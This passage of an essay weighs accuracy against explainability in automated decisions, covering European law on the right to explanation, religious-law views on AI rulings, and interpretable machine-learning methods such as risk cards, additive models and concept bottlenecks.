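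Vredenburgh's argument fits some medical decisions better than others. A patient who doubts a diagnosis of melanoma can ask for a biopsy, which tests the diagnosis directly. A patient left off a transplant list has no such test and needs to know the rule to object. Yet nearly all the citizens' jurors chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys. They may have been thinking about who would benefit from better matches, while Vredenburgh is concerned with the person who loses out. Her argument has less force for fatwas, since a questioner can go to another mufti, but more for a religious court whose judgement people cannot escape.

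Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They argue that the explanations people propose are unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or less effective than other ways of getting what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, would evaluate automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

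An auditor can check hiring outcomes for signs of discrimination without seeing the employer's reasons. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires one protected group at less than about four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. An employer that hired 50 per cent of white applicants and 35 per cent of Black applicants would fall below that threshold, since 35 is 70 per cent of 50. Vredenburgh accepts the method, and adds that the employer should then have to justify its procedure.

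A statistical audit is much less useful to one person whose file contains the wrong income. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. How rare they are is partly a factual question, and a count is likely to miss people who never learn the reasons for a decision. Vredenburgh admits that an explanation achieves nothing if there is no way to appeal.

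### What European law requires

European law contains duties to explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People can also request meaningful information about the logic involved. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself.

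Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. Edwards and Veale warned in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) of a "transparency fallacy", in which the information people receive gives them only the illusion of a remedy. They noted that privacy law already expects ordinary people to do an unreasonable amount to protect themselves.

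*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

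The ruling requires something close to a faithful explanation, because it concerns what the agency actually did with the data. It does not require the justification that Vredenburgh thinks people most need for an appeal.

The EU's AI Act goes further in Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces. The article applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then require "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and the administration of justice.

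It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A few days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed much of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Formally, the right therefore already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect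 until December 2027.

Neither law helps the patient with the mole much. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices come under Annex I. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions seldom apply if a doctor makes the final diagnosis. Article 86 does not cover religious advice either, because Annex III does not list it.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) doubts that a machine's explanations can serve the purposes that reasons serve in law. It identifies four: improving the decision, supporting due process, respecting people as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. A judge who must write down reasons may notice a mistake and change the judgement. An explanation that software adds to a prediction offers little of that benefit, and a fluent language model could produce explanations that manipulate the people who receive them.

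### Tom, Chris and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a model's decisions would be defective even if it always reached the decision a good judge would have reached, so that nobody needed to appeal. The thought experiment replaces human judges with a "syntax monster", which predicts, word for word, the judgement a human judge would have written. It does this by studying statistical patterns in existing texts, including the papers the parties have filed. A Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, makes equally perfect predictions from the positions of physical particles.

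The judgement orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. An honest Martian would have to answer that particles were arranged in a certain way, and an honest syntax monster would say that certain words tend to follow others. Neither answer addresses why Tom ought to pay, which is what he wanted to know. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk out of court.

The standard is deliberately low. A judge's reason can be bad, as long as it is the kind of thing that could justify a decision. "There is a rule, and I am applying it" would be enough, even from a judge who applies rules mechanically. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI fails even this test because it works from correlations, and that better data or more computing power would make its predictions more accurate without giving it reasons.

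The monster could do some other jobs perfectly well, such as forecasting markets. Its reports would lack nothing that an economist's contain, because the economist also works from causes and correlations. Diagnosis seems to be similar, since whether a mole is malignant is a question of fact and the doctor's reasons are evidence about the tissue. The argument therefore doesn't apply to London's main examples, but it does apply to a decision about which of two patients should have the only bed in intensive care, and to a posek's answer that a family may eat the stew.

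The best reply comes from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses at length. Volokh would accept an AI judge that could justify its decisions with persuasive legal arguments, and he deliberately does not require those arguments to describe how it reached them. Jewish law may already have something like this. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Michael Broyde gave ChatGPT 4.0 rabbinic sources and found that it could use them to address new questions. He left others to decide whether this was reasoning or cutting and pasting.

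Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that an onlooker could write a justification for the monster's judgement too, but the judgement would still have rested on word patterns. In many cases the law allows several outcomes, and part of what makes one of them right is that a legitimate process selected it. Deciding by reasons has a claim to legitimacy that prediction lacks. Human judges could review every case from the beginning and supply proper reasons, but then the AI's decision would be redundant. Overworked judges might also approve whatever the AI had written.

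This defence relies on a disputed view of what a legal decision is. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prophecy of what courts will do, and a perfect predictor would make such prophecies very well. Abraham's machine posek rests on a similar idea, since he treats a ruling as information about the law. Anyone who shares that view can accept the syntax monster's answers. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that such a legal system is possible, and argues only that people should not want one.

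The comparison with human judges also raises a difficulty for this view. A judge's decision about a debt depends on the activity of neurons, which is not itself legal reasoning. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasoning takes place at a higher level of description than brain chemistry, and that most philosophers do not think reasoning reduces to chemistry. But a defender of AI can similarly argue that the arithmetic on a model's weights is the lower level and that applying a rule might be the higher one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects this argument on the grounds that AI systems, however advanced, only predict what people would consider correct. Someone who thinks that a language model can apply a rule in its chain of thought will not accept that premise. Juries are a further problem, since they decide serious cases without giving reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and is unsure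 that any available answer fully meets it.

A model trained only on verdicts is the most vulnerable to this argument. It has no text of a rule to apply, and if it permits the stew because the question contains the word "drop", it closely resembles the syntax monster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa*, Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint about AI in Islamic law that it works by probabilistic correlation, and so cannot weigh local custom, intention or the public interest, or tell conclusive evidence from speculative evidence. Some of these are claims about ability, which muftis could test by giving a system suitable cases, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi's point would still apply if the system passed.

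### How far religious law asks for reasons

Religious law does not always require a ruling to come with its reasons, so a machine that gave only verdicts would not necessarily fail by the law's own standards. In an article published by Tzohar, an organisation of Israeli rabbis, Yuval Cherlow distinguishes codes, which state general rules, from responsa, which apply the rules to a particular situation. He adds that the two overlap, since responsa also establish principles and codes sometimes deal with specific cases.

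When Maimonides compiled his code of Jewish law, the *Mishneh Torah*, in the twelfth century, he generally left out his sources and arguments. His critic Abraham ben David of Posquières complained that he could not tell why he should give up his own view for that of Maimonides. In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo also wrote a short code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, but he had already set out the sources and disputes in a much longer work, the *Beit Yosef*, where readers could look up the reasons.

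Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, objected to relying on codes alone. He preferred a scholar who reasoned from the Talmud, even at the risk of error, to one who ruled from a code without knowing the reasons, whom he compared to a blind man walking. This is close to the view that a verdict without reasons is defective even when it is correct. But Loew was criticising people who give rulings, and did not say that everyone who asks a question must understand the answer. Litigants have a stronger claim to reasons, since the Talmud says that judges write down the reason for their decision if a party asks them to.

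Islamic law addresses the questioner's position directly through the concept of taqlid, which Sunni legal theorists usually define as accepting someone's opinion without knowing the proof for it. Most of them permit or even require laypeople to follow a qualified scholar in this way, often citing the Qur'an's instruction to ask those who have knowledge. They generally forbid it to a scholar capable of ijtihad, which means deriving a ruling from the sources. Twelver Shia jurists also direct laypeople to follow a qualified scholar.

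Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, argued that a layperson who follows a mufti is not acting without proof, because there is proof that laypeople must follow muftis, just as a judge must accept qualified witnesses. His argument resembles Durán's reliabilism, because it gives the layperson a reason to trust the source rather than a reason for each answer. In the thirteenth century, al-Nawawi advised laypeople not to demand the mufti's proof, although they could ask for it afterwards to put their minds at rest. He also reported an earlier scholar's opinion that the mufti must give the proof if it is conclusive, but not if it depends on reasoning a layperson could not follow. A minority, including Ibn Hazm in eleventh-century Spain, rejected taqlid altogether.

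In both traditions, a cook or a patient can usually act on "permitted" or "you are exempt" without hearing an argument. But the scholar is expected to have one, and other scholars can ask to hear it. If an opaque model gives the same answer, the layperson may not notice a difference, but nobody can supply the argument.

### Who may give a ruling

In *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* (2023), first published on the website Torah Musings, Rabbi Gil Student imagines a machine that has mastered all of rabbinic literature and reasons like a rabbi with perfect recall. He concludes that it could not issue a ruling, even though it would have no trouble giving reasons.

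His argument starts from a medieval distinction. The Talmud forbids a pupil to rule in the presence of their teacher, but Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century authority, allowed the pupil to repeat a ruling from a published book, because this passes on information, while a new ruling creates something. Student uses this distinction to explain why one rabbi may not permit what another has already forbidden. He suggests that a rabbi's ruling on a chicken gives it its religious status for the person who asked. Issuing a ruling is also a religious duty, so only someone bound by the commandments can do it. A qualified woman or even a child could therefore rule, but a learned gentile could not, and still less could an AI.

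Student presents this as a suggestion and says he knows of no text that expressly bars a gentile from ruling. He would let a machine find existing rulings for the public, gather sources for a rabbi and propose ways of answering a question. Student (2025) also thinks Jewish law could allow a book of Torah scholarship written by AI, including new interpretations, if senior scholars review and endorse it, so his objection is not to the quality of a machine's reasons.

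Cherlow reaches a similar conclusion, but his reason is the relationship between the questioner and the person who answers. He expects AI's responsa to become almost indistinguishable from those of a great rabbi. He also doubts that AI's lack of feeling is decisive, because it could learn how emotions work from past responsa, and some human authorities hardly use emotion in their rulings. In Exodus, Moses tells his father-in-law Jethro that the people come to him "to seek God", and Cherlow takes this to mean that they want more than a practical solution. In his view, a written responsum connects the questioner with a person who belongs to a chain of authorities, and knowing that a person wrote it matters even if the text would have been identical. He admits to wavering between hoping and predicting that religious Jews will not turn to AI.

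Other writers also give the human a role that no argument could fill. *AI Paskening Halacha* compares the rabbi to a witness. When people presume that something is forbidden, they need a qualified witness to say that it is kosher, and they likewise need a living rabbi to permit a doubtful item. Meerangani and colleagues say that AI lacks intention and consciousness of God, and cannot be morally responsible before God for its legal reasoning. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* includes the command in Deuteronomy to follow the authorities' ruling. The verse makes obedience depend on who gave the ruling, and does not mention whether they explained it.

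All of these arguments are about authority. Under them, a rabbi who says only "permitted" has authority, while a machine lacks it even if its explanation is complete, faithful and legally sound. Better explanations or accuracy would therefore not make the machine more acceptable, so Abraham instead denies that present-day rulings have this kind of authority. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is also unconvinced by a secular version of the argument, which holds that judges must belong to the community they judge. The objection is that colonial judges ruled on communities they did not belong to.

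The accuracy camp can also point out that Student's distinction leaves many everyday questions to the machine. If repeating an established rule is not a ruling, an AI can tell the cook about the sixtieth part of milk. Only new or delicate questions would require a person, and for those Student wants the posek to evaluate the sources, think through the circumstances and decide. A posek can do that with a machine's argument, but a bare "permitted" from an opaque model gives the posek nothing to evaluate. A rabbi who adopted it would be giving it an authority that, on Student's account, comes from doing that work.

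## The view that accuracy and explanation need not be traded

London and his critics argue over what a hospital should do when nobody can understand the more accurate model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks hospitals seldom face that choice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She urged developers to build interpretable models from the start, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

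Rudin's claim mainly concerns tables of data whose columns mean something by themselves, such as age or number of previous arrests. She argues that on data like these, a short formula often predicts about as well as a neural network once developers have prepared the columns properly. She allowed that some high-stakes task may need an opaque model, but wrote that she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

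Rudin came to this view through a project she began in 2007, helping New York's power engineers to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. They used dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. As she recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she could discuss the simple models with the engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

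Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. COMPAS's long form also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

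Three public rules matched COMPAS's long secret questionnaire, but that doesn't show that they would match a well-trained neural network. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably follow it if its owner published the formula. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation attached, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize.

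### Many good models, and a simple one among them

Why should a simple model be able to keep up? Rudin's answer builds on an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001. Many datasets allow a multitude of different models with about the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

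Rashomon set = all models f with Loss(f) ≤ Loss(best model) + ε

Here ε is a small allowance for extra loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends making it small enough that the extra loss makes little or no practical difference. A developer can then choose any model in the set for its other qualities.

Suppose a complicated model puts the risk of death at 11 per cent for patients aged 60 and 13 per cent for those aged 61, and both figures match the data exactly. A simpler model gives 12 per cent to everyone. With equal numbers of patients at each age, and the same −ln loss as before, the complicated model's average loss is 0.3665 and the simple one's is 0.3669. If ε is 0.001, the simple model is in the set.

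In general, if the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains some complicated model and all the models close to it. Smoothing out that model's small bends gives a simpler function nearby, which is therefore also in the set. The argument holds only if the set is large enough to include such neighbours and the class of simple models is flexible enough to come close to the complicated ones.

When outcomes are noisy, many models tend to predict about equally well. Some patients may die while others with identical records live, so no model can predict their deaths closely. When the outcome is nearly certain, simplifying a model can make its predictions much worse. If one group has the disease 1 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, predicting each group's own rate gives a log loss of 0.056, while predicting 50 per cent for both gives 0.693.

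Semenova and colleagues suggest a way to use this idea without measuring the set, which is to run several standard algorithms first. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. In all 52 public datasets the team examined, allowing more complex models reduced the training error at first and then made little further difference. The datasets were tables of modest size, so this is evidence about data of that kind.

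### A risk score on a card

Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems simple enough to add up by hand. The invented example below estimates the risk of dying from pneumonia.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for every patient | −4 |
| Aged 80 or over | +1 |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | +1 |
| Diastolic blood pressure below 50 | +1 |
| Cancer | +1 |

The total s is the logarithm of the odds of death, and converts to a probability as follows:

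probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A patient aged 84 who takes 35 breaths a minute, with no other finding on the list, scores −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, which means a risk of 12 per cent. Low blood pressure would raise the score to −1 and the risk to 27 per cent. A doctor can check every step and adjust the result for something not on the card.

A machine can choose the points. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise this quantity:

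average loss + λ × number of findings used

If λ is 0.01, a finding is included only if it reduces the average loss by at least 0.01. The search is hard because 20 candidate findings allow 21^20 combinations, or about 3 × 10^26. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more computing and more expert time than opaque ones.

Suppose the best neural network has a loss of 0.300 on these patients and the card has a loss of 0.306. With ε set at 0.01, the card is in the Rashomon set. But the network might put the 84-year-old's risk at 9 per cent and the card might put it at 12, so a hospital that admits everyone above 10 per cent would admit this patient only if it used the card. Models with nearly equal average loss can disagree in this way about many patients. A doctor can see from the card why its estimate is high, but not whether the network's lower estimate is better.

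### The asthma pattern

The case London discussed, in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, is the standard example of what an interpretable model can reveal. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

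Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because they usually went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that they tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

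The researchers were confident that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining it without the asthma column, but they had no way to tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home too. They chose logistic regression for use on patients because anyone could find and change its asthma weight.

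Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible kind of interpretable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 11 per cent had died, and 46 measurements for each. Their additive model calculates risk like this:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of measurements

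Each f is a curve that the computer learns and a doctor can inspect. The curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties, and levels off in the late eighties. A points card would have to replace this curve with one or two steps. The asthma term lowers the risk score, as it did in the 1990s, and a doctor who sees this can delete the term or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues compared the model's AUC with those of other methods on this task and on a second one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

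| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing the terms. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's group believes that the old neural network also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about either condition.

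Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set if it predicts that asthma lowers risk, because the test patients received the same special care. An insurer could use the model as it is to forecast deaths, but a hospital could not use it to choose treatments. London's remedy, testing the model in the job it will do, should also find the problem, but only after some patients have been exposed to it.

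Reading the model also has limits. Doctors spotted the asthma term because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would probably miss a misleading term that agreed with medical opinion, and they might delete a surprising one that was right. Large models are also hard to read in full. The model for returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show the ones that matter most for each patient. *No silver bullet* argues that even for decision trees and rule lists, the reasons people read off by hand can be full of conditions that made no difference. It proposes using a program to compute reasons that are correct and contain no unnecessary conditions.

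### The gap in recent measurements

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, July 2026) gives a recent measure of how much accuracy interpretable models give up. It compares six methods on 40 datasets, of which 24 are real, from fields such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 are artificial. LightGBM and XGBoost build boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are hard to beat on tabular data. The explainable boosting machine descends from Caruana's additive model. RuleFit and Krishnamoorthy's own two methods, IAIML-R and IAIML-A, produce short lists of rules and terms. The results on the real datasets were as follows.

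| Method | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.898 | 134 |

The compact models score about one AUC point below the boosted trees, which means that out of 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case, they would rank about one more pair in the wrong order. The explainable boosting machine scores almost as high as the boosted trees. It has over 2,000 table entries to read, though people can plot them as curves. So whether these data show a trade-off between accuracy and explanation depends partly on how short a model must be to count as interpretable.

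Results on individual datasets differ from the averages in both directions. On three small medical datasets, covering hepatitis, heart disease and diabetes, the better of Krishnamoorthy's two methods beat all the others by 0.5 to 1 point. These datasets have only 155 to 768 patients, and a complex model can easily learn chance patterns in samples that small. On an artificial dataset based on modular arithmetic, IAIML-A scored 0.710 and IAIML-R scored 0.997, so the choice of interpretable method can matter far more than the typical gap.

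Developers can also extract rules from a neural network. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small networks on three clinical datasets, then evolved sets of if-then rules to reproduce the networks' answers. Their program repeatedly altered and recombined candidate rule sets, and kept those that agreed best with the network while using few conditions. In the version below, the researchers trained each network on patients in the middle 90 per cent of the data and tested it on similar patients and on those with extreme values.

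| Dataset | Network, similar patients | Rules, similar patients | Network, extreme values | Rules, extreme values | Average conditions in rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

The rules were one or two points less accurate than the network on familiar patients and one to nine points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. In another split of the breast cancer data, however, the network was more accurate on extreme values, at 98.7 per cent against 93.0 for the rules. The network may also have contributed little to the rules' accuracy. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved equally concise rules directly from the original labels, the accuracies in the same 90 per cent split were within about 1.5 points of those above.

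A hospital that replaced its network with the extracted rules would have an interpretable model. If it kept the network and used the rules to explain it, the rules would be a post-hoc explanation, and would be wrong wherever they disagreed with the network.

Li (2026) goes further in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, claiming that giving explanations can make a model more accurate. Li built a system from three language-model agents. One writes rules describing patterns in the data, a second predicts from those rules, and a third studies the mistakes and revises the instructions for writing the rules. The language model's weights never change. The system predicted which bank customers would close their accounts with 92.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.3 per cent when the same model predicted without explanations and 90.2 per cent for the winning entry in a public competition.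 Its typical error in predicting survival times after transplants was 19.8 months, compared with 21.3 without explanations.

Li's other tests show where the gain came from. Without the agent that studies mistakes, accuracy on the bank data fell to 83.8 per cent. With a single pass and no revision, it was 73.6 per cent. Writing explanations made the predictions worse until the system had corrected them against known answers. The content of the explanations also mattered, because in a third application, to clicks on a video platform, repeatedly training the model with uninformative text of the same length did not produce the gain.

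But Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it matches real patterns in the data, and Li's measurements don't establish whether it identifies what produced a particular output. The rules also come from a language model, not from reasons given by experts. The study weakens the claim that explaining always reduces accuracy, but leaves open whether a doctor's own reasons would help in the same way.

### Photographs and free text

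Rudin's view is weakest, though, for photographs, such as those of moles and retinas, and for free text, such as the questions that reach a posek. Rudin herself writes that enormously complex neural networks now dominate computer vision and language processing. A single pixel means nothing to a dermatologist, so a card that awards points for pixels would explain nothing, even if it worked. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects more broadly that models people can read directly cannot adequately handle many important real problems.

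Rudin attributes the exception to the absence of noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a large network can keep improving, whereas two people with the same criminal record may behave differently. Medical photographs don't fit either case neatly. The dermatologists whom Cino and colleagues tested barely agreed with the labels on the hard skin images, which suggests considerable noise. That noise may limit how much a complex model can improve the final decision, but a model must still extract features such as a ragged border from the pixels before a short formula can use them.

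Rudin's collaborators have tried to build networks that show how they classify images. Their prototype network, trained on photographs of birds, stores typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Because this sum is the actual calculation, the matched parts are a faithful account of the last step. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and a viewer may not know whether colour, texture or lighting made two patches match.

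Being able to see which evidence a model uses matters a great deal for medical images. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of them. The word identifies the type of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a model could be much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment.

### Predicting the findings before the verdict

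One way to get meaningful columns from a photograph is to train a network to produce them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this design its usual name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the model estimates a fixed list of named findings, or concepts, from the image. The second part predicts the verdict from those estimates alone. For a mole, the first part might detect asymmetry, a ragged border and uneven colour, and the second might combine them in a points score.

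Developers need an expert's findings as well as a verdict for every training case. They can train the two parts separately, or together with a combined loss:

total loss = loss on the verdict + λ × sum of the losses on the findings

A larger λ gives the findings more weight in training. With λ at zero, nothing would make the unit labelled "ragged border" respond to ragged borders.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on X-rays of arthritic knees, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Predicting the findings first did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was about 0.42 of a severity grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The design was less accurate than an ordinary network at identifying 200 species of bird from 112 visible attributes. The ordinary network got about 17 per cent wrong, a bottleneck model trained in one piece about 20 per cent, and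 one with separately trained parts about 24 per cent.

A doctor can also correct the findings, which is not possible with an ordinary network. If the knee model misses a bone spur, the doctor can mark it as present and the second part will recalculate the grade. In a simulation, supplying the right values for two findings reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The scores for the named findings may carry information that the names don't cover. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles they find suspicious, a ruler in the photograph will predict melanoma. The first part of the model could then report a 0.91 probability of a ragged border when it detects a ruler and 0.90 when it doesn't. A doctor would read both as "ragged border". The second part could learn to treat the extra 0.01 as a sign of melanoma, but the explanation on the screen would leave out the ruler.

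Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that it happens in practice, and that models can pass on information unrelated to the concepts through the exact probabilities. Training both parts together encourages leakage, because the extra information can reduce the loss on the verdict. Training them separately does not fully prevent it, since probabilities still contain more information than a yes or a no. Rounding every finding to yes or no blocks the ruler's signal, but it also discards the difference between a slightly ragged border and a very ragged one. Some of a leaky model's accuracy may therefore come from evidence that does not appear in its explanation, and a fair measurement of the accuracy lost by requiring an explanation should use a version that leaks less.

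An incomplete list has a similar effect. If the list omits the mole's growth since spring, the model must either do without that evidence or include it in its estimate of another item on the list. Kitchen questions suit the design better, since the law specifies many of the relevant facts. A model could first estimate whether the milk was less than a sixtieth of the stew and whether the spill was accidental, and then apply a written rule. The rule would both describe and justify the model's last step, and a posek could check each fact with the cook.

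### Training on the reasons as well

A list of findings gives the evidence but not the expert's reason for deciding. Developers can instead train a model on experts' rationales as well as their verdicts. In 2019 Michael Hind and colleagues at IBM proposed a simple version, called TED, in which the expert attaches a reason to each training decision and the model learns to predict both. If two dermatologists called a mole melanoma for different reasons, their labels would differ, such as "melanoma, ragged border" and "melanoma, growth", and a model that confused the two would have a higher loss.

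Hind and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy in two examples, tic-tac-toe and loan decisions. In both, the possible reasons were few and followed known rules, whereas the reasons given in doctors' notes and responsa are far less orderly.

In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues ran a large test of free-text explanations. Workers recruited online explained, for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, why the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained only on the answers was right 84.0 per cent of the time, and one that gave its answer and then an explanation scored the same. Accuracy fell to 81.7 per cent when a model had to write an explanation first and answer from that text alone. However, in a sample of correctly answered cases, the researchers judged nearly two-thirds of that model's explanations correct, compared with about a third for the model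 that answered first.

Those models were primitive by the standards of 2026, so the loss of 2.3 points may not apply to current ones. The comparison is still useful because it separates two things a developer might mean by training on reasons. A model that answers first can learn to produce reasons that sound like the approved ones without using them to reach its answer. Training can instead force the answer to depend on the written reason, which reduced accuracy somewhat in this comparison. Separate tests are needed to show whether a current model's answer depends on its chain of thought.

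Collecting the reasons is the main expense, and Li notes that reliable explanations to train on are often costly to obtain. The method also assumes that experts can state their reasons correctly. Medicine has vast archives of diagnoses with little or no reasoning attached, while Jewish law has an unusually good supply of written reasoning in its responsa.

### Finding out whether a field faces a trade-off

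Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Applying either rule would require comparing the two kinds of model fairly, and most published comparisons are not designed to do that.

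For a fair comparison, both models should learn from the same cases and the same information about each case. One should not get the photograph while the other gets only the patient's age. Their developers should put equal effort into tuning them, then score both on patients from hospitals that were not in the training data, against biopsies or outcomes where possible. If the reference standard is only the opinion of the experts who labelled the training data, the model that scores higher may just be copying their habits more closely.

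The hospital should decide beforehand how large a gap in accuracy would matter, which means choosing ε. It also needs enough cases to detect a gap of that size. Suppose an opaque model is 1 percentage point more accurate than an interpretable one in a test, and exactly one of the two is right in 6 per cent of cases. With 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the interpretable model might be better. With 10,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

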